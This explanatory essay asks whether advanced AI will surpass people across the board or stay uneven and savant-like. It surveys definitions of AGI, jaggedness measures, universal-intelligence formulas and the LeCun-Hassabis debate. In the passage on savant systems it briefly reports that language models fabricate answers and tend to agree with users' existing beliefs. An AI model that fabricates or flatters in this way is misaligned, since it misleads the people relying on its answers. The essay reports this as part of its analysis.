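# Would Advanced AI Exceed Human Comprehension, or Remain Narrow and Savant-Like?

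## The two pictures and the two questions they raise

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, playing chess or diagnosing an illness. For most of the field's history, each machine did one such thing. The best-known systems today are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A single model can draft a contract, fix a computer program and discuss a poem. These models' abilities have grown fast, and researchers disagree about where this will lead.

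In one picture, very capable AI stays lopsided, far beyond people at some tasks but still failing at others that most people find easy. In the other, the gaps fill in until one system surpasses people at practically everything, perhaps by thinking in ways no human can follow. Toner described both expectations in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Many of the people Toner talks to think the gaps will close. Some foresee an AI that could replace any remote employee, while others expect AI to fix its own weaknesses once it can do AI research. Toner suggests that AI may keep getting better and also keep failing in important ways. This is compatible with AI overtaking people at most or all things in the long run, so part of the disagreement is about what happens before then.

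### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

A chess program is the standard example of *narrow AI*, a system that performs only one task or a small family of tasks, however well. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera could not make a legal move.

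*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is roughly an AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGIs, because they could discuss many topics and attempt many tasks. Those models fell far short of OpenAI's definition.

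The idea of *superintelligence* is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth). The date was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument also doesn't strictly require a machine that is good at everything, since one that excelled only at designing machines could start the same process.

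The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the definition of superintelligence most people now use. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* describes an intellect that would far surpass even the cleverest people in nearly all fields, from science to social skills and wisdom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* shortens this to any mind that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest".

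Suppose someone asks each of three systems to win a game of chess, arrange a summer of camps for two children, and find a treatment for a disease that has none. A chess program will beat any human at chess but cannot do the other two tasks. A language model will attempt all three, with results that may range from excellent to useless. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which remains hypothetical, would do each task better than the best human specialist.

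*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, turned this ladder into a grid. One axis is *performance*, or how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. The other is *generality*, or the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
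|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, a voice assistant | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, a chess computer | None |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None (this would be superintelligence) |

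A general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise its rating. ChatGPT was rated so low because Morris and colleagues judged the language models of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. Mathematics has since become one of the strongest subjects for such models, so the 2023 ratings in the last column are not a reliable guide to current systems.

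Superintelligence, in the bottom right-hand corner of the grid, may also have abilities that people lack altogether. Morris and colleagues suggest these could include decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals.

The grid is vague where the two pictures diverge. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks is enough for generality, and they offer only two columns, narrow and general. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to this either-or treatment in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Degrees at least make it possible to describe a system that is no longer narrow but not yet general.

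### Savant systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks the usual sequence, from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, leads people to watch for the wrong thing. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) argues that language models are already general intelligences in the same sense as dogs and octopuses, because they combine material from different subjects and senses and respond flexibly to new situations. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, which no person can, but they also fabricate answers and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes, more than most normal adults do. Schneider uses the term *savant system* for an AI that is superhuman in some abilities and clearly below ordinary humans in others. Her wider class of *hyperintelligent* AI includes both savant systems and superintelligences, and she uses it in the first premise of her argument that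 people and machines are joining into "global brains".

A savant system in this sense need not be narrow. The chess program is narrow; a chatbot with strange gaps can have enormous range.

Schneider argues that AI could reach superintelligence without first becoming "strict AGI", meaning an AI whose cognitive abilities are indistinguishable in practice from those of a normal human. Language models already exceed humans in speed and in the amount of text they can draw on. To turn one into a strict AGI, engineers would have to fix its weaknesses and also reduce its strengths to human level, and no designer would do the second just to meet a definition. If engineers fix the weaknesses without reducing the strengths, the system goes from savant to superintelligence without ever having a human cognitive profile.

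The argument works, but it depends heavily on the word "strict". The Google DeepMind grid sets a minimum for a general system and no maximum, so Schneider's improving savant would count as an AGI at some point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where every climber passes the three-quarter mark, though not all by the same path. They doubt, however, that there is a single mountain to measure. The argument still supports a practical warning that anyone who waits for a machine that seems like a person, as a sign that superintelligence is near, may still be waiting after superintelligence has arrived. Schneider does not claim that it will arrive. She allows that AI may never outpace people in every respect and could stay deficient in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality.

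The word "savant" comes from savant syndrome, which describes people with a cognitive or developmental disability and an extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date across centuries. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, is a famous example. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that many autistic people object to the label. It replaced the insult "idiot savant", a stereotype that others have long applied to autistic people. But many highly intelligent autistic people have no significant cognitive deficit, and some so-called savants are not autistic. The scholar Joseph Straus recommends treating such skills as part of the normal variation in human ability. When applied to a machine, the word describes only a pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

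### Where "jagged" comes from

AI researchers more often call the same unevenness *jaggedness*. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the image in a study of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. About half did 18 product-development tasks that the researchers expected the language model GPT-4 to handle well. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it and worked 25.1% faster. The rest worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. On this problem, 84% of consultants without GPT-4 answered correctly, compared with 71% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those also given a short introduction to using it.

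The researchers chose the hard problem because it was hard, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such failures are. It does show that skilled people working in their own field could not tell which side of the "frontier" a task was on. The frontier is jagged because tasks that look equally difficult to a person fall on both sides of it.

*Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the word's later use. On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence", meaning that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems yet get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before. The meaning had shifted a little, since Karpathy was describing the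 model alone and the consultant study was about people working with AI.

Both uses take people as the standard. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) say this explicitly in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. Humans have uneven abilities too, and a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as humans would count as smooth.

### How developers make and test a language model

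A language model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In *pretraining*, developers run enormous quantities of text from websites and books through the network. The network repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment, and the training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly. This takes more than grammar, because the network must have learned some chemistry to continue a chemistry lesson correctly.

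A network fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. According to Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), the recipe at the start of 2025 was pretraining, then finetuning on examples of good answers, then *reinforcement learning* from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. With human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. During 2025, the leading companies added a long stage that uses *verifiable rewards*, which are scores a program can compute by checking a mathematical result or running a software test. Karpathy observes that models trained this way developed strategies that look like reasoning to humans, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Engineers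 write the training procedure, but they do not write these strategies or individually choose the many numbers that training produces.

Developers therefore learn what a model can do largely by testing it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. On the AIME, for example, an American mathematics competition with 15 questions, human contestants average 6.24 correct answers and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 13.20, according to the 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people average 64.2% and the same model scores 41%. Scores like these on different benchmarks make up a *capability profile*, which can change quickly. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 on the AIME and 75% on ARC-AGI-1, above the human average on both.

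A high benchmark score doesn't necessarily show general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a 2019 argument by François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Google DeepMind grid, finds that existing tests leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

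### Breadth and comprehensibility

The discussion so far has concerned how broad an AI's abilities are. The second picture adds a claim about whether humans can understand what the AI does. The usual definitions do not settle that question. Morris and colleagues leave it out on purpose. They define AGI by what a system can accomplish, not by how it does so, which means an AGI may or may not think in a human-like way.

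Any combination of answers to the two questions is possible. A spelling checker that works from a word list and written rules is narrow and easy to understand, since a programmer can open it and find the rule that flagged a word. AlphaFold is also narrow, and it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape better than the world's top scientists. But its skill lies in learned parameters, and a biologist who confirms the shape in a laboratory cannot simply read from them why the protein folds that way. A broad system that people could understand is still hypothetical. An example would be an AI that did all kinds of office work as a competent employee would and left notes a colleague could follow. It would be an AGI on many definitions, and it might be no harder to supervise than the employee. People worry most about systems that are both broad and opaque. Schneider describes a possible network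 of AI services whose processing is too complex for its owners to predict or understand, and present-day language models are already a partial example.

"Understand" can mean several things here, as an example from chess shows. Suppose a superhuman program gives up its queen on move twenty and goes on to win.

- **Checking the result.** Anyone who knows the rules can confirm that the final position is checkmate.
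- **Following the steps.** A patient amateur can replay the game and see that each move was legal and what it threatened.
- **Explaining why it holds.** This means saying what it was about the position that made the sacrifice sound, in terms that would help in other positions. A grandmaster may need days for it, or fail.
- **Predicting what the system will do next.** A person who could name the program's moves in advance could play as well as it does. Yet a beginner can safely predict that it will win.

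One of these grades of comprehension can be present without the others. For example, a computer can check every step of a formal proof written in a language such as Lean, even if no mathematician can yet explain why the theorem is true.

People often cannot predict how well a language model will perform. A user may be able to follow and check an answer written in plain English, but cannot tell whether a nearly identical question will get an equally good one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a small change in phrasing, length or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident error. This unevenness makes an AI harder to understand, so a savant-like AI would not necessarily be easier to understand than one that was better than people at everything. The superior AI might in one respect be easier to predict, because people could count on it to succeed even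 if nobody could explain how.

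## Can intelligence be ranked on a single scale?

An AI that did better than people at everything would plainly have surpassed them, but one that does better at most things and worse at the rest is harder to judge. People who predict that AI will "surpass general human intelligence" assume that someone could judge it. They treat general intelligence as a quantity, like weight, that a person and a machine both have in some amount.

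### A formula for intelligence

The best-known attempt to define such a quantity is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They start from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

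- **π** is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions.
- **μ** is an environment, which is a task together with its rules. An example is a game of guessing how many of two coins will land heads. The environment gives the agent observations and a numerical reward for doing well.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
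- **V** is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- **2 to the power −K(μ)** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its results in every environment.

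There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

The formula sensibly gives narrow systems low scores. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue would get almost no reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

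They were less sure where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. If not, AI may already have matched general human intelligence by this measure in 2007. Nobody can check, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) accept that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and work on approximations instead.

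A deeper problem is that the length of the "shortest program" depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it, much as the length of a text depends on its language. This hardly matters for most uses of Kolmogorov complexity. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator of fixed length is added at the front, and that length is trivial beside a string of a trillion bits. But in the intelligence formula each extra bit halves a weight, so a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine can change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

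In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how bad the problem can get. They describe an environment in which one opening move brings full reward forever and the other brings none, and choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent that starts with the right move scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. With similar constructions, they bring an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the top of the scale, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, arbitrarily close to the bottom. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

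These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. A principled definition of a natural machine would answer the objection, but they know of none. One could allow only machines that need just a short translator to some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

Even with a sensible machine, the weights are a poor match for what people want to know. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those of 100 bits or less. Running a hospital would surely take far more than 100 bits to describe, so two agents could differ enormously at tasks like that and still have nearly the same score.

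### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Some critics go further and doubt that general ability is possible. They often cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s. According to these theorems, if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well, on average, on cases they have not seen.

To see why, suppose a learner has watched a thousand sunrises and must predict whether the sun will rise tomorrow. For every logically possible history that continues with a sunrise, there is another that is identical up to today and continues without one. If all histories are equally likely, the past is no guide to the future, and any method of prediction will be right half the time. Researchers normally try several learning methods on data held back for testing and keep the one that does best. Under the theorem's assumption,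 Wolpert (2020) shows in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, they would do just as well by keeping the worst.

Nobody believes that, because nobody thinks all possible worlds are equally likely. Wolpert says explicitly that the theorems are not an argument for this assumption. He uses it to work out what makes an algorithm succeed, which is how well the algorithm matches the problems it is actually used on.

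In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that if data were drawn evenly from all possibilities, as the theorem assumes, they would almost always be random noise. Fewer than one string in 500 could be shortened by even ten bits. Real data compress well because they contain patterns, and data on very different subjects seem to share the same bias towards simple patterns. To test this, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as pictures, and trained networks designed to recognise images on them. The networks learned well enough for the researchers to prove that they would do much better than chance on new cases. GPT-3, an early language model, favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, as did untrained language models with random parameters.

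Wolpert warns that knowing the world is not uniformly random does not by itself show which algorithm suits it. A preference for simple patterns is itself an assumption about the world. That is fair, but Goldblum and colleagues have evidence that this assumption suits the data people actually collect. The theorems rule out a learner that is good at every conceivable problem, but they don't limit how well one learner could do across all the problems that share our world's structure.

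### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet accepts that ability is always relative to a range of problems, so *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from those it practised on. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

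Chollet makes these allowances because, he argues, developers can raise a system's skill on a benchmark just by giving it more training data. Given unlimited examples, a look-up table could "solve" any video game by finding the most similar recorded situation and copying the move. It would beat everyone despite having learned almost nothing. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

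Legg and Hutter wanted a scale of intelligence that did not depend on humans, while Chollet thinks the range of human tasks is the only one we can sensibly use. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Someone who runs well probably also swims and climbs well, so fitness looks like a general quality, but the fittest athlete would die at once on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when researchers ask for the *longest* route, people do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. They solve two-dimensional packing puzzles easily, three-dimensional ones with difficulty and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

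On this view, it makes sense to ask whether an AI exceeds human intelligence, as long as we specify the tasks. Chollet sees no reason why a machine could not learn more efficiently than people or handle a wider range of tasks. He doesn't claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence is efficiency in learning. A child may learn a language faster than a professor, but most people would still go to the professor for advice.

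### The problem of weights

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks, a system might learn languages quickly and practical skills slowly, and a single score would have to weigh one against the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general ability is real. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. A person is more general than a chess program by almost any standard. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and no objectively correct way to divide them up or decide how much each should count. A system that scores 3.56 under one reasonable scheme will score very differently under another that is about as plausible.

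A single score on a human intelligence test carries a lot of information because people who are good at the puzzles tend to be good at other things too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this is a fact about one species. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, but this does not show that they have the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people. How closely different abilities are correlated in AI systems has to be measured, and the weaker the correlation, the more a single score leaves out.

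An example with invented scores out of 100 shows how much a ranking can depend on the weights given to each task. Systems A, B and C each attempt three tasks, and two judges combine the scores. The first judge cares mostly about mathematics, so she weights it at 60% and the other two tasks at 20% each. The second cares mostly about planning and gives that the 60% weight instead.

| System | Mathematics | Contract drafting | Event planning | First judge's total | Second judge's total |
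|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 40 | 74 | 54 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 75 | 64 | 70 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 80 | 87 | 81 |

The first judge ranks A above B, and the second ranks B above A. Neither is mistaken, and no further testing would settle which system is more intelligent overall.

System C beats A and B on every task, so both judges rank it first, as would any other judge who gave every task some positive weight. C's lead over A is 5 times the first weight, plus 10 times the second, plus 40 times the third. Every term is positive, so the total is too. The judges don't even have to agree on how to scale the marks, as long as they agree on which system did better at each task.

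The argument from weights is therefore a reason not to rank a savant system above or below people. It is a much weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition compares minds domain by domain and doesn't require a total score. His phrase "virtually all domains" does allow for exceptions. If people kept an advantage in one domain, a judge could rank them first by giving that domain nearly all the weight, but few would find such a lopsided weighting convincing.

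Leike and Hutter prove that when the list of tasks includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent is better than another across all of them. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that, from the first point where their actions differ, rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. The claim that a system is better at everything therefore needs a limited list of tasks. People have to choose those tasks and will disagree about borderline cases, but agreeing on which tasks to include is easier than agreeing on exact weights.

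Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a machine could be extremely capable across a wide range of work. But because machines are built so differently from us, they think a system with some weaknesses relative to people is much more likely than one that outdoes people at virtually everything. This prediction about how AI will develop does not follow from the point about weights.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

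Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, wants to drop the word "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as moving around and interpreting what they see. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

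They then criticize the usual definitions of AGI. They consider it inconsistent to call human-level ability "general" when humans are specialists, and they make the same objection to Chollet. They call Legg and Hutter's aim infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They also say nobody could assess whether an AI meets OpenAI's definition, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

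Their alternative is *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect such systems to consist of specialised parts, with different AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry, for example. They argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them, and that training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at each.

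Several of these arguments are weaker than they look. Legg and Hutter's scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that specialists outperform generalists, but taken at face value, the theorems give specialists no advantage either. An algorithm does better when it fits its problems, and one system may fit a great many problems if they share enough structure. The argument about limited resources is stronger, though Goldfeder and colleagues grant that tasks with a common structure can help each other during training. Their new measure also requires weights. Someone who wants a single speed of learning has to decide which tasks to time and how much each counts, and they don't specify what makes a task useful.

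The paper describes a system that could learn to beat people at *anything* they do, which is not a savant, despite the paper's title. Such a system would be broader than many proposed AGIs, at least once it had time to learn. A company that owned one could train it for any job it chose. For anyone worried about AI overtaking people, it would differ from a general intelligence mostly in engineering and timing.

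### Hassabis's defence of generality

The same disagreement had become public a little earlier. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, the ability to do well at every computable problem.

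Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he called human brains extremely general because in theory they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximate *Turing machines*, idealised computers that can run any program. He also used the chess example to argue for this generality. Carlsen may not play perfectly, but Hassabis found it remarkable that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather could invent chess at all, let alone science and the Boeing 747.

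Goldfeder and colleagues answer that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because real brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis's side appeals to Turing machines, but being able to run any program is very different from finding the right one. A cheap home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited memory, and no one would call it generally intelligent. LeCun's side counts all the possible problems that people cannot solve, but Goldblum and colleagues show that nearly all of these are noise with nothing to learn. Hassabis's side has stronger evidence in how much people have mastered that evolution never prepared them for, and LeCun's side has it in chess, a problem with plenty of structure at which people turned out to be far from the best possible.

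People are general in the sense that they can learn an enormous variety of things, even though they are often mediocre at them by any standard other than their own. Hassabis can defend the concept of general intelligence without claiming that machines already have it. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, though not from models built exactly like today's. LeCun is much more doubtful that language models will reach AGI. Yet if his view of people is correct, they are easier to surpass, since a machine could outdo a specialist in the specialist's own field without being good at every possible problem.

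## How uneven current AI systems are

A system that beats people at every task ranks above them however the tasks are weighted, so it matters how far current systems are from doing that. The best current systems solve extremely hard mathematics problems but cannot yet take over the work of a small research group. Several teams have tried to measure this unevenness by comparing AI with people across many abilities.

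### The jaggedness index

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed a way to express jaggedness as a number. They first convert a model's result on each task into a *z-score*, which is how many standard deviations the result is above or below the human average. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model with a z-score of 1 does better than about 84% of people, and a model with a z-score of 2 does better than about 98%.

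Some z-scores would be enormous, or even infinite on tasks that no human can do, so the formula clips them at a limit C:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here x is the model's score on task i, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the human scores. If C is 3, no result counts as more than three standard deviations above or below people. The *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

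$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

J is 0 if the gap between a model and people is the same on every task, whether the model is much worse than people or much better. J rises as the gap between the model's strengths and weaknesses grows, up to a maximum of C.

Morris and colleagues compare, as an example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with those of humans on the AIME mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. On the AIME, the model scored 13.20, while humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts the model 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the puzzles, it was about one standard deviation below the human average.

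| Model | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. The newer model is better at both tasks and smoother.

This doesn't establish a general trend, and Morris and colleagues offer it only to illustrate the method. The puzzles happened to be a weakness that the newer model had largely fixed. If the second task had been one where the newer model did no better than the older one, the gain in mathematics would have raised J to about 1.66. J also depends on which people the models are compared with. AIME contestants are much better at mathematics than most adults. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the ceiling of 3 in mathematics, which would make J about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3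 for the newer one.

The ceiling also biases the index. Suppose a system has true z-scores of 3 and −1, and its successor has 10 and 1. The distance between strength and weakness has grown from 4 to 9, but the index counts the 10 as only 3, so J falls from 2 to 1. As more of an AI's strengths pass the ceiling, J increasingly tracks only whether its weaknesses are improving. A falling J would be good evidence that they are, but it could not show that the AI's abilities were becoming more equal.

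### A score for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025, scores AI systems on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system that matched a well-educated adult on all of them would score 100%.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
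|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what they learn from recent experience, such as the plot of a film or a colleague's corrections. An assistant with GPT-5's profile would know more facts than most of its colleagues, but someone would have to brief it again every day.

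The total score doubled in two years, but the ten scores that make it up did not become more even. A well-educated adult would score 10 on each, so the spread of the scores roughly measures jaggedness. Their standard deviation rose from 2.7 for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, because mathematics and reasoning improved a great deal while storage, retrieval and speed did not improve. Jaggedness fell in the Gemini example, so the direction of the trend depends on which abilities one tests.

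Each mark is capped at 10, so the score shows an AI's gaps well but hardly shows its superhuman strengths. It also deliberately excludes physical skills and specialist expertise. Because the marks are weighted equally, a system with no long-term memory loses only ten points, though many jobs require it. Both models are far behind the best systems of late 2026, so the table can't show whether the memory gap is still as wide.

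### Comparing AI with human levels of ability

Even a long list of benchmark scores does not explain why a system fails. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare the problem to high jumping. We can predict how an athlete will do at a three-metre bar if we know they can clear two metres, but we can predict very little if we know only that they cleared 85% of their attempts at unknown heights.

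Prunty and colleagues had two language models rate 19,535 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much they required each of several abilities. They intended level 1 to be a demand most adults could meet and level 5 one that only a small minority could. They then used a statistical model to estimate, from each AI's right and wrong answers, the level it could handle on eight abilities.

Profiles of six systems from Google and OpenAI, published in August 2026, showed similar strengths and weaknesses. The average level was 5.6 for factual knowledge, 4.1 for social cognition and 4.0 for language, but only 2.0 for planning actions, 1.2 for "instrumental reasoning" about actions and objects, and 0.3 for object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Planning varied the most with the strength of the system. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25, and the next-best system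 only 2.37.

These levels are less precise than they look. The systems answered 46% of questions involving object permanence correctly and 65% of those involving social cognition, a much smaller difference than the one between 0.3 and 4.1. The rest of the difference in levels comes from the statistical model's assumptions about how abilities combine. No question reached level 5, so the 5.6 for knowledge is an extrapolation. Prunty and colleagues have not yet tested the levels on people, and several of the systems were small, cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini. The order of strengths and weaknesses is more trustworthy than the distances between them.

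How much a weakness matters depends on whether a strength can make up for it. Careful planning can make up for a poor memory for appointments, but excellent spatial reasoning can't make up for never having learned to drive. Suppose a job needs two abilities equally, and an AI scores 9 on one and 1 on the other. Its ordinary average is 5. Its geometric mean, which Prunty and colleagues use to judge whether a system suits a task, is 3. If the weaker ability is a strict bottleneck, its overall score is 1. Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees which abilities their work required. Planning was among the most important for nearly every activity, so a weakness in planning would affect most jobs.

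Another approach is to place AI models and groups of people on the same statistical scales. An index from late August 2026 has four such scales and nine human tiers, from the average person to committees of experts. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models were above every tier. On long tasks that require a series of actions, they were about level with a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. The fourth scale covers older question-answering tests that nobody has run on the newest models.

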